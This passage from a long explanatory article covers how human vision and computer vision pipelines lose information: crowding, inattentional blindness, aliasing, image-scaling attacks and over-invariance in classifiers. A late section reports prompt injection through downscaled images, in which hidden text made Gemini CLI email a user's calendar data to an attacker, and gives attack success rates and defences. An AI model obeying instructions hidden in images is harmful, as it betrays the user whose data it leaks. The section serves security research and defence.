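| Optic nerve, scaled from guinea pigs | about 9 million | Koch and colleagues |
| Optic nerve | 1 million | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of the first visual area | 10,000 | *The restless brain* |
| Behaviour | about 10 | Zheng and Meister |

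No single figure for the optic nerve's information rate can be exact, partly because the rate depends on conditions. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* that ganglion cells fire more and convey more information as surrounding light increases.

Spreading a message over many slow-firing cells saves energy because it takes fewer impulses. Koch and colleagues calculated that sending 300 bits a second takes about 140 impulses if each cell fires 4 times a second, but 270 if each fires 40 times a second. However, *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that cells in awake mice fired 34 times a second on average and carried 0.3 bits per impulse, against 2.3 in retinas studied outside the body. Their total of 7.5 bits a second per cell is close to the guinea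 pig figure, so the awake mice used far more impulses to send about the same information. The extra firing may have had a benefit, since simple weighted sums could recover the stimulus from it more easily.

Zheng and Meister estimated the information rate of human behaviour by counting the possible outcomes of a task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Their other examples range from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50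 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Critics mainly question what the figure leaves out. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the typing estimate counts which key is pressed but ignores variation that does not alter the outcome, and that all the estimates come from people using a natural body in a fixed task. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, was more willing to see a basic limit, at "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

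The gap remains despite the objections, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. The sensory figures measure how much information an eye can send or does send, while the behavioural figure measures how many outcomes a person chooses among. A driver on a clear road makes almost no choices for minutes at a time, yet must be able to notice a child anywhere in the scene. Ten bits a second from the eye would be enough only if the eye could select in advance the ten that would matter. Zheng and Meister propose a device for blind people that would make a similar selection by describing the important objects in a scene aloud, but its computer would need the full picture to decide which objects were important.

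### The crowded edge of vision

Coarse sampling explains only part of what people miss outside the fovea. *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* notes that if sharpness were the only limit, people could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. The main obstacle is crowding, in which nearby objects make a target hard to identify. Under Bouma's law, a rule of thumb, neighbours interfere within about half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. Objects within about 5 degrees of a pedestrian who is 10 degrees off to one side would therefore interfere. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* credits Denis Pelli with pointing out that crowding matters more than sharpness for recognising patterns, even in the fovea.

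Crowding also changes what things look like. In *The Neural Correlates of Crowding-Induced Changes in Appearance*, Anderson, Dakin and colleagues (2012) surrounded a patch of random noise with four striped patches. When people viewed the noise from the corner of the eye, it looked striped too, and they could not tell it from its neighbours.

One explanation is that the brain keeps summary statistics for each region of the periphery, such as average orientation, and loses the exact arrangement. This would help with some tasks and hinder others. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* reports that as the stimuli grew larger, people became better at telling types of texture apart and worse at telling apart two samples of the same texture.

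Freeman and Simoncelli tested the idea in 2011. Their computer model divided an image into overlapping regions that grew with distance from the centre of gaze, and recorded texture statistics for each. They then generated new images with the same statistics but otherwise random content. If the brain keeps only these statistics, the new images should be metamers for a person who looks at the centre. The critical scale is the largest ratio of a region's width to its distance from the centre at which people still cannot tell the images apart. Across four observers it was about 0.5, which matched both Bouma's law and the cells of the brain's second visual area. Some researchers concluded that, away from the centre of gaze, people experience little more than texture.

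Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that the observers had compared two generated images with each other and had never seen the originals. This left a gap in the evidence because two patches of static are also hard to tell apart, but either is easy to tell from a photograph. Wallis and colleagues used 20 photographs and showed three images one after another, two of them identical, so guessing would find the odd one out a third of the time. At a scale of 0.5, every participant could tell originals from generated images. The critical scale was 0.36 for photographs dominated by textures such as grass and gravel, and 0.22 for scenes with faces, buildings or clear objects.

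Broderick and colleagues used simpler models on much larger images, 53.6 degrees wide. One model kept only average brightness in each region, and the other also kept the strength of patterns at several sizes and orientations.

| Images compared | Critical scale | Width of region 10 degrees from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Two generated images, texture model (Freeman and Simoncelli) | about 0.5 | 5 degrees |
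| Original and generated, texture-like photographs (Wallis and colleagues) | 0.36 | 3.6 degrees |
| Original and generated, scene-like photographs (Wallis and colleagues) | 0.22 | 2.2 degrees |
| Original and generated, pattern strength (Broderick and colleagues) | 0.065 | 0.65 degrees |
| Original and generated, brightness only (Broderick and colleagues) | 0.017 | 0.17 degrees |

The last two values are small because a model that keeps fewer kinds of statistics has to keep them on a finer grid to produce a convincing image. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, Broderick and colleagues found that the critical scale hardly depended on the photograph. The photograph did affect how visible the distortions became above that scale. Even large distortions were hard to see in a picture of a llama, much of which looked like cloud, but they were easy to see among the straight edges of New York buildings.

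The choice of comparison matters more than either disagreement. When observers compared two images that Broderick and colleagues had generated from random noise, the pattern-strength model's critical scale was 0.25, at which it kept only 2.6 numbers for every 100 pixels. When observers compared a generated image with the original, the model had to keep 34.7. An experimenter could therefore conclude that human vision reduces its input 38-fold or only threefold, depending on the comparison. For one observer, an author of the study, starting the generated images from other photographs instead of noise lowered the critical scale to 0.114. People do have peripheral metamers, but comparing generated images with each other exaggerates how much people fail to see.

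### Missing a gorilla

Attention removes more of the input, even at the centre of gaze. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed 192 people a film of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit or carrying an umbrella took about 5 seconds to cross the scene. Overall, 46% of the viewers did not report noticing her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

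The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people who followed the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. People were apparently filtering what they saw by colour, which suited the counting task but made those following the white team more likely to miss the gorilla.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe, in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps called nodules in CT scans of lungs. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task reported it either. The radiologists found far more nodules than the untrained people, so their attention was well fitted to the task.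 The result doesn't show whether they would also miss an unexpected sign of disease, because radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla.

### Unseen or unreported

All these studies depend on asking people whether they noticed something. A "no" can mean that they saw nothing, or that they had a faint impression and did not trust it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, separated these two cases in five experiments with about 25,000 people, each of whom was shown the unexpected object only once.

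In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% answered correctly; guessing alone would give 50%. If each of them either knew the side or guessed, about 27% knew.

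The result held for people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. It also held, more weakly, for a coloured shape that crossed the display for 5 seconds while people counted bouncing squares. People who denied seeing the shape did better than chance on its colour and form, but not on its location.

To measure caution, Nartker and colleagues asked some people the same question when no object had appeared. Signal detection theory combines the two kinds of "yes":

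d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of people who said "yes" when the object was there, F is the share who said "yes" when it was not, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The value d′ measures how well people could tell the two cases apart, and c is above zero if they leaned towards "no". In the last experiment H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so people leaned towards "no".

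These findings indicate that in some inattentional blindness, the visual system keeps information that people do not report, rather than discarding it. The effect is small in some tests. In the last experiment, people who denied seeing the shape had scores equivalent to roughly 52% correct for its colour and 55% for its form, assuming no bias towards either answer. The results also describe groups and cannot show which individuals retained something. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that people were faintly aware of the object, but accept that the answers could come from unconscious processing. In either case, the eye had captured the information, so a warning that directs attention could help, whereas a sharper view might not.

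### Drivers who looked

Crash investigators describe some drivers as having "looked but failed to see". Typically a driver stops at a junction, looks, and pulls out in front of a motorcycle in plain view. The most detailed European data come from the Motorcycle Accidents In Depth Study, which covered 921 crashes in five countries. In 36.6% of them, investigators judged the main cause to be another driver's failure to perceive the motorcycle or moped.

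That share is an upper limit for drivers who looked, because it includes drivers who didn't. British police records also combined the two groups under "failed to look properly", which for years was the contributory factor officers recorded most often. Investigators also depend on drivers' own accounts, and drivers have reasons to say they looked.

Experiments can separate the possibilities better. Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018) asked 56 adults to judge whether traffic photographs showed a safe or unsafe situation, then added an unexpected motorcycle or taxi to the last photograph. Among those shown the motorcycle, 65% failed to notice it, compared with 31% for the taxi. Motorcycles are smaller than taxis, but they are also rarer, and drivers may tune their attention to what they usually meet. However, judging photographs on a screen differs greatly from deciding whether to pull out at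 a junction.

Robbins and colleagues studied a task closer to driving in *The "Saw but Forgot" error* (2019). People in a simulator decided when to cross a junction and then reported which vehicles had been approaching. They sometimes left out a vehicle they had looked at, more often a motorcycle than a car. Robbins and colleagues suggest that continuing to look around pushed it out of short-term memory. If so, some drivers see the motorcycle, forget it within seconds and sincerely report afterwards that it was never there. Telling these drivers to look harder would not help much, but it might help them to say "bike" aloud, as the group has suggested.

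### Misdirection

Magicians exploit the limits of attention. In *Magic and fixation* (2005), Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler recorded people's eye movements while a magician made a cigarette disappear by dropping it into his lap in full view. Most people missed the drop the first time, and whether they saw it did not depend on where they were looking, so diverting their attention was enough to hide it.

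A different trick makes people see something that does not happen. In an experiment that Kuhn and Land published in 2006, a magician threw a ball into the air twice and then only pretended to throw it. When he looked up as if following the ball, 68% of viewers reported seeing it leave his hand, compared with 32% when he looked at his hand. The viewers had not looked at the place where they said they had seen the ball. Their eyes accurately registered empty air, but they saw a ball because they expected one, and the magician's gaze strengthened that expectation.

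### Are illusions errors on unusual inputs?

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution if it is unlike the examples a system learned from. The online essay *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* applies this idea to people. On this view, the brain has learned assumptions that work in ordinary scenes, and an illusion is a picture that breaks them. In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, two squares are the same grey, but one seems to lie in the shadow of a cylinder and looks much lighter unless the surroundings are removed. In a real room it would be lighter, because a surface in shadow must be paler to reflect as much light as one outside the shadow.

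In the discussion below the essay, a reader objects that an attacker can push a network towards almost any wrong label, while illusions produce a few specific errors that people easily discover. Someone replies that many of those attacks work on only one network, and that people can move around and look again. The contrast is also less sharp than it seems, since small machine-made changes to an image can sway human judgements too.

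The losses in human vision are a stricter test of the essay's view, which fails part of it. Colour metamers, crowding and the filling-in of the optic-disc blind spot occur in every ordinary scene. The moon near the horizon is a common sight, yet it looks too large. Even with familiar inputs, a guess that is right on average will sometimes be wrong. The view works better for the checker-shadow picture and the vanishing ball, where the eye receives enough information but an assumption overrides it.

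Studies of driving in fog show why it matters which inputs count as unusual. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains several errors in motion perception with a model that assumes slow motion and relies more on this assumption when contrast is low. The model fits an experiment by Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in which people in a simulator underestimated their speed in fog and drove faster. But the simulated fog lowered contrast equally at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. When Pretto and colleagues simulated this effect of distance in 2012, people overestimated their speed and slowed down.

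## Image resizing and sampling before the network

Evolution shaped what the eye leaves out. In a camera system, engineers first discard information when they choose the exposure, frame rate, file format, crop and image size. No network can recover that information from a single frame.

### Light, time and framing

Each cell in a camera sensor adds up light during the exposure, and above a certain total its reading stops rising. If a simple camera has brightness levels from 0 to 255 and its exposure is set so that the wall inside a tunnel reads 50, anything more than about five times as bright as the wall reads 255. In the sunlight beyond the exit, a white van and the pale road behind it may both exceed that limit and appear as a single white patch. A shorter exposure would separate them, but it would push the dim parts of the tunnel towards zero, where noise hides small differences. Many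 car cameras therefore combine several exposures into one frame. This widens the range of brightness they can record, although a moving object may be in a different place in each exposure.

The frame rate limits what a camera can record over time. At 30 frames a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 93 centimetres between frames, which rarely matters for tracking other vehicles, but flicker is harder to handle. In the earlier example of an LED traffic light that is lit for 1 millisecond in every 10, the exposures came at random times. If they come exactly 30 times a second, the lamp goes through 3⅓ cycles between frames, so the frames always fall at the same three points in the cycle. Depending on when the camera started, the lamp either looks dark in every frame or looks lit in one frame out of three, so that it seems to blink ten times a second when it actually flashes 100 times.

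Lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards faint detail. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, strengths of 7 and −5 both round to zero, so two different faint textures can come out identical.

Cropping removes whole regions of an image. A common method for classifiers shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 × 224. On a 1920 × 1080 frame, this keeps 43% of the area. If the camera's horizontal field of view is 60 degrees, the crop removes everything more than about 15 degrees to the left or right of centre. Driving software more often cuts off the sky or the bonnet, which usually removes little useful information but can remove a traffic light directly overhead.

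### Sampling and aliasing

Shrinking a picture means describing it with fewer samples. The sampling theorem, associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, gives the condition for doing this without ambiguity:

f_T > 2 f_max

Here f_max is the highest frequency in the signal and f_T is the number of samples per unit of time or distance. In a picture, frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, so the finest stripes need more than two samples per cycle.

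Suppose a fence repeats every 5 pixels and a program keeps every fourth pixel, which gives only 1.25 samples per cycle. The samples fall on positions 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the pattern before repeating, so the fence in the small picture appears to repeat every 20 original pixels. A real fence with bars four times as wide would give the same samples. Engineers call this false pattern aliasing, and the blinking traffic light is the same effect in time.

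Resizing methods differ in how many source pixels they use for each pixel of the small picture. Nearest neighbour copies one. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the two closest pixels in each direction, so up to four in all, and bicubic interpolation uses up to 16. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel in the block that the new pixel replaces. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on the share of source pixels that can affect the result:

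r ≤ σ² / β²

where β is the shrinking factor in each direction and σ is the width, in source pixels, of the window that the method averages over. The table applies this to a fourfold reduction and to the 13.5-fold reduction from a 3024-pixel phone picture to a 224-pixel classifier input.

| Method | Window width σ | Most pixels used, fourfold | Most pixels used, 13.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 0.5% |
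| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 2.2% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Area averaging | same as β | 100% | 100% |

In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries kept the bilinear and bicubic windows at a fixed width, while the Pillow library widened them as the shrinking factor grew. Bilinear resizing could therefore ignore most of a picture in one library and use all of it in another.

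When a program shrinks a frame threefold, nearest neighbour keeps only one column of pixels in three. It therefore misses a dark post 2 pixels wide in one of three possible positions, and the post can flicker in and out of view as the car moves. Area averaging always registers the post, but more faintly. If the post has a brightness of 50 and the background 200, a new pixel that covers the post's full width has a brightness of 100.

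### A pedestrian at 100 metres

A person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 100 metres spans about 1 degree. A camera that spreads 1920 pixels evenly over 60 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so the person is about 31 pixels tall. (An ordinary lens spreads its pixels less evenly, and a person near the centre is about 28 pixels tall.) If software resizes the frame to 640 pixels across, the person's height falls to about 10 pixels.

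A detector converts the image into a feature map, a grid of cells that each hold a list of features. The stride is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells. With a stride of 32, the 10-pixel pedestrian is less than a third of a cell tall. The same cell also has to represent the road, kerb and parked cars around the person.

Some driving models have used much smaller inputs. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) noted that an NVIDIA sample driving model used input images of 200 × 66 pixels, although the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images of between 320 × 240 and 1928 × 1208 pixels. The table gives the pedestrian's height in pixels for three input widths, assuming that resizing keeps the whole view and its proportions.

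| Distance | Time to reach at 100 km/h | 1920 pixels across | 640 pixels across | 200 pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.6 s | 31 | 10 | 3 |
| 50 m | 1.8 s | 62 | 21 | 6 |
| 32 m | 1.2 s | 97 | 32 | 10 |

When the image is 640 pixels across, the pedestrian must be within 32 metres to fill the height of one cell. A car braking firmly from 100 km/h, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 55 metres to stop, not counting reaction time.

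A detector may still detect an object smaller than a cell, because each cell's features draw on a wider area of the picture. Many detectors also use finer maps with a stride of 8, in which the 10-pixel pedestrian is just over one cell tall, but a finer map cannot restore pixels that resizing removed. Detectors generally do worse on small objects, and COCO, a standard test collection, has a separate score for those that cover fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. The pedestrian, about 9 pixels wide in the full-size frame, falls in that group even before resizing.

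### Image-scaling attacks

Skipping pixels also lets an attacker hide a second picture in an image. When a program shrinks an image fourfold in each direction by nearest neighbour, it reads one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 6% of the total, controls everything the network receives. A person looking at the full-size image mostly sees the unchanged pixels.

Xiao and colleagues introduced these image-scaling attacks in 2019. The attacker wants people to see a source picture S and the network to see a target picture T, and looks for an image A that satisfies

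A ≈ S and scale(A) ≈ T

where scale is the resizing step. Many large images shrink to the same small one, so there are many candidates for A, and some of them may closely resemble S. The network can then recognise T perfectly well. A better network would not help, since the sheep has already turned into a wolf by the time the network receives it.

The standard example of the attack used sheep and wolves. The attack worked on the default resizing methods of three popular machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Xiao and colleagues then tested image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The services kept their resizing settings private, but the group could infer them from the services' answers. They hid a picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them "sheep" or "goat" with the highest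 confidence. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. The group had no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world, but suggested that it could get banned pictures past content moderation. It could also corrupt a training set without anyone noticing, because the labels would look right to a person checking the full-size images.

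The attack needs a large reduction in size, and its dark specks show up on a white background. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 participants. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the shrinking factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's wider bilinear and bicubic windows, they always spotted the hidden picture, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

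Attacks on area averaging required even larger changes. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically against it that could still make the small picture match the target, but the target was visible in every full-size image. One version typically changed about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Area averaging is therefore a strong defence, and many libraries already include it. However, the altered pixels still enter the average, and their traces sometimes cause a wrong label.

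The group's other defence replaces each pixel that the resizing step will use with the median of nearby pixels that it will skip. A few extreme values barely change a median, so an attacker has to alter about half of a neighbourhood to control it. The filter stopped every attack image made without knowledge of the defence and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. It left the label unchanged for about 99% of unaltered pictures. Its running time grows with the square of the shrinking factor, but it was still almost ten times faster than the classifier it protected.

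*Adversarial Preprocessing* claims that this defence "prevents all possible attack variants". The claim holds up reasonably well for attacks on resizing alone, but Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, designed attacks that target resizing and the classifier together, and included ways around the 2020 defences. Such an attack only needs a change that misleads the classifier, rather than a complete hidden wolf. Detection is another option. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report reliably detecting attacks that altered the whole small picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector.

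### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

AI assistants that accept pictures have made the old weakness more serious, because they can read text in a picture and may follow it as an instruction. Many newer models accept images of various sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits hid written commands in images so that the text became legible only after shrinking. The attack worked on the assistant Genspark and on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image but sent the model the smaller one.

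In the most serious case, a user gave an innocent-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and the hidden text made it email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack worked partly because the researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, and Zapier's default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

According to a summary by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said that the product was not vulnerable by default and that the risk arose only if a user turned off safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, since Zapier's default settings may differ from Google's. Google's response addresses the data theft but not the mismatch between the picture the user sees and the one the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the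 picture that the model receives, and requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Requiring confirmation would help even if the resizing were perfect.

Estimates of how often such attacks succeed vary widely. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87–91% for a method that queries the target model repeatedly and adapts each image. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, fixed their 300 test images before querying any target, and counted a success only if a model reported the hidden text in the small version but not in the 512 × 512 original. Averaged over four commercial models, the results depended heavily on the size of the small version:

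| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The highest rate therefore comes from a stress test that shrank each image to an eighth of its original width and height. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, AI agents that operate a browser followed the hidden instructions in only about 4% of cases.

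These images also work differently from the sheep and the wolf, because the hidden words form broad shapes beneath a fine texture, such as leaves or woven cloth, that shrinking smooths away. Shrinking by averaging all the pixels should therefore leave the words readable or even make them clearer. Generic changes to the input gave little protection in the group's tests, but a detector that checked whether the model's readings agreed at several sizes cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the harmless comparison images.

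### What filtering and more pixels can restore

Averaging before shrinking suppresses false patterns and leaves an attacker no skipped pixels to exploit, but it cannot preserve detail too fine for the smaller image. With any filter, the pedestrian at 100 metres still shrinks from about 280 pixels to about 31. Quiring and colleagues also warn that weighting pixels equally can blur structure that a network needs for recognition.

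Preserving detail requires a larger input. A frame 1920 pixels wide has nine times as many pixels as a frame 640 pixels wide with the same aspect ratio, so layers whose work grows in proportion to the number of pixels need nine times the arithmetic. Less computation is needed if the network receives a small version of the whole frame and a full-resolution crop around the horizon, where distant pedestrians appear, but the crop has to cover the right area. Models that drop image tokens to save computation must also select which parts of the image to keep, but they do so later in processing.

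Neither more pixels nor filtering can recover the white van outside the tunnel or the LED pulse between two exposures. For the van, more pixels would only give a finer grid of identical white values, and filtering would average them to white again. Capturing the van or the pulse requires a different exposure, a sensor with a wider dynamic range or another frame taken at a better moment.

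## What a trained network learns to ignore

Even if enough pixels survive resizing to show an object clearly, a network may not use them. It can reach a very low error on its training pictures while ignoring properties that people consider essential. This leads to over-invariance, where the network gives the same answer even though the input has changed in a way that matters.

### Red discs and blue squares

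Suppose a data set contains only red discs labelled "disc" and blue squares labelled "square". Colour and shape each identify the label perfectly, so either one alone is a sufficient representation for this data set.

A very simple classifier gives each picture a score:

score = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape

Shape is 1 for a disc and −1 for a square. Colour fills the whole object, while shape shows only at the outline, so let the colour signal be three times as strong, at 3 for red and −3 for blue. The classifier converts the score into a probability of "disc", 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For every picture in the data set, the cross-entropy loss is then

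loss = ln(1 + e^(−(3w₁ + w₂)))

Only the total 3w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. A total of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 whether it comes from colour, shape or a mixture. Training starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to the strength of its signal, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. When the total reaches 5, w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5, so colour contributes 4.5 to the total and shape contributes 0.5. By then the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 and each adjustment to the weights is about 1/75 of its original size, so w₂ grows very slowly from that point.

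| Picture | In the training set? | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red disc | Yes | 5 | "disc", 99.3% |
| Blue square | Yes | −5 | "square", 99.3% |
| Blue disc | No | −4 | "square", 98.2% |
| Red square | No | 4 | "disc", 98.2% |

Testing the classifier on more red discs and blue squares would never reveal the problem. Adding blue discs and red squares to the training set would solve it, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing. A deep network's arithmetic is far more complicated, but the same loss can also leave useful features unused.

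### One picture's scores with another's content

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the input real classifiers leave unused. This is hard with an ordinary network because its layers discard information. The group therefore built an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it receives and can run backwards to recover the input exactly.

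They trained one such network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A fixed set of 1,000 outputs, called z_s, gives one score per class. The remaining outputs, z_n, do not affect the label. The network was about as accurate as ResNet18, a widely used classifier. It misclassified 29.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18.

To create a hybrid, the group ran pictures A and B through the network, combined A's class scores with B's remaining outputs, and ran the network backwards:

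x = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

Here F is the network and F⁻¹ is the same network run in reverse. The hybrids looked like B, apart from some coloured blemishes, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. The swap also worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The group got nearly the same result in an ordinary network, ResNet152, by adjusting one picture in small steps until its class scores matched another's.

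The outputs that the original classifier ignored, z_n, contained enough information to identify almost every MNIST digit. A second classifier that received only z_n misread 0.34% of the digits, compared with 0.39% for the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the training objective to

−ln p(correct label | z_s) + ln q(correct label | z_n)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. In the second, q is the probability that the second classifier gives the correct label. Training adjusts the second classifier to raise q and the network to lower it, which reduces the information about the label in z_n. A further term keeps the training stable. The network's error on MNIST hardly changed, at 0.38%, but the second classifier's error rose to 27.7%. Swapping z_n between digits now changed the handwriting style but not the digit.

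Jacobsen and colleagues' figures suggest that they did not remove most of the label information from z_n, although they conclude that they did. The second classifier was still right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. That accuracy requires at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit. Their proof that the new objective protects a network assumes that no label information remains in z_n.

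They also built a version of the colour-and-shape problem from MNIST. During training, every picture contained an extra clue, either one added pixel whose position revealed the digit or a type of background texture that went with it. For the test they removed the pixel or paired textures with digits at random. None of the networks misread more than 0.6% of the digits while the clue was in place. Without it, their error rates were:

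| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 38% is relative to the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 percentage points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test. That is a real gain, but the improved network still misread a third of the digits after a single pixel was removed.

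### Pictures that only one network recognises

Jacobsen and colleagues chose what to put into each hybrid. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise instead, so that the network alone determined the result. They recorded the features that one stage of a network produced for a photograph. Then they adjusted the pixels of the noise in small steps, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the noise produced nearly the same features at that stage. They called the result a model metamer and accepted it only if its features matched the photograph's far better than the features of two random pictures match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

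People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from stage to stage and ended near chance for all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger collections. Many of the final metamers looked like static, yet the networks classified them as reliably as the photographs. Networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

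Networks that learn without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers at their last stages, so training with cross-entropy on labels cannot be the only cause of over-invariance. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered pictures to the training set, made metamers easier to recognise in every network the group tried, though never as easy as photographs. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet, a network in which some layers shrink their feature maps much as software shrinks a frame, also helped at intermediate stages but hardly at the last.

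Other networks, like people, usually could not recognise metamers that matched a standard network's late features. People did better on the sets of metamers that other networks recognised better. Much of the over-invariance therefore seems to be specific to the individual trained network rather than a general difference between machines and people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. Metamers that matched a single network's late features remained unrecognisable, but those that matched several networks at once could look natural.

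The test has limits. A network that passed on its input unchanged would get a perfect score, because its only metamer would be the original photograph. The search also finds only a few of the pictures that share a set of features. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search on the late layers of a standard network and found pictures that differed more from the original than metamers did, yet other networks recognised these pictures far more often than metamers. A metamer that looks like static shows that a network cannot tell that static from a bird, but not how often the network will confuse two ordinary photographs.

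### Shortcuts and texture

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a network learns rules that work on test pictures from the same source as its training pictures but fail elsewhere. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that scored well partly by detecting rulers, which dermatologists tend to place beside marks they already suspect.

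The best-known shortcut is texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed ImageNet classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The classifiers mostly labeled the pictures by texture, while people mostly labeled them by shape. Repainting the training pictures in random artistic styles made texture useless as a clue, and networks trained on those pictures relied more on shape.

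Texture bias has weakened in some larger networks. Researchers at Google reported in 2023 that when a network with 22 billion weights named either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. But a network that relies on shape can still be over-invariant and classify some static as a cat. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on restyled pictures, and people found these networks' metamers no easier to recognise than those of standard networks.

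### Fifty-one pixels are enough

Carter and colleagues asked how much of a picture a classifier needs. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Their program temporarily masks each remaining pixel in turn to find the one whose masking lowers the network's confidence least. It then masks that pixel permanently and repeats the search. They kept the last 5% of pixels, or 51 out of 1,024.

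| Accuracy | Whole picture | Chosen 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 trained on whole pictures | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
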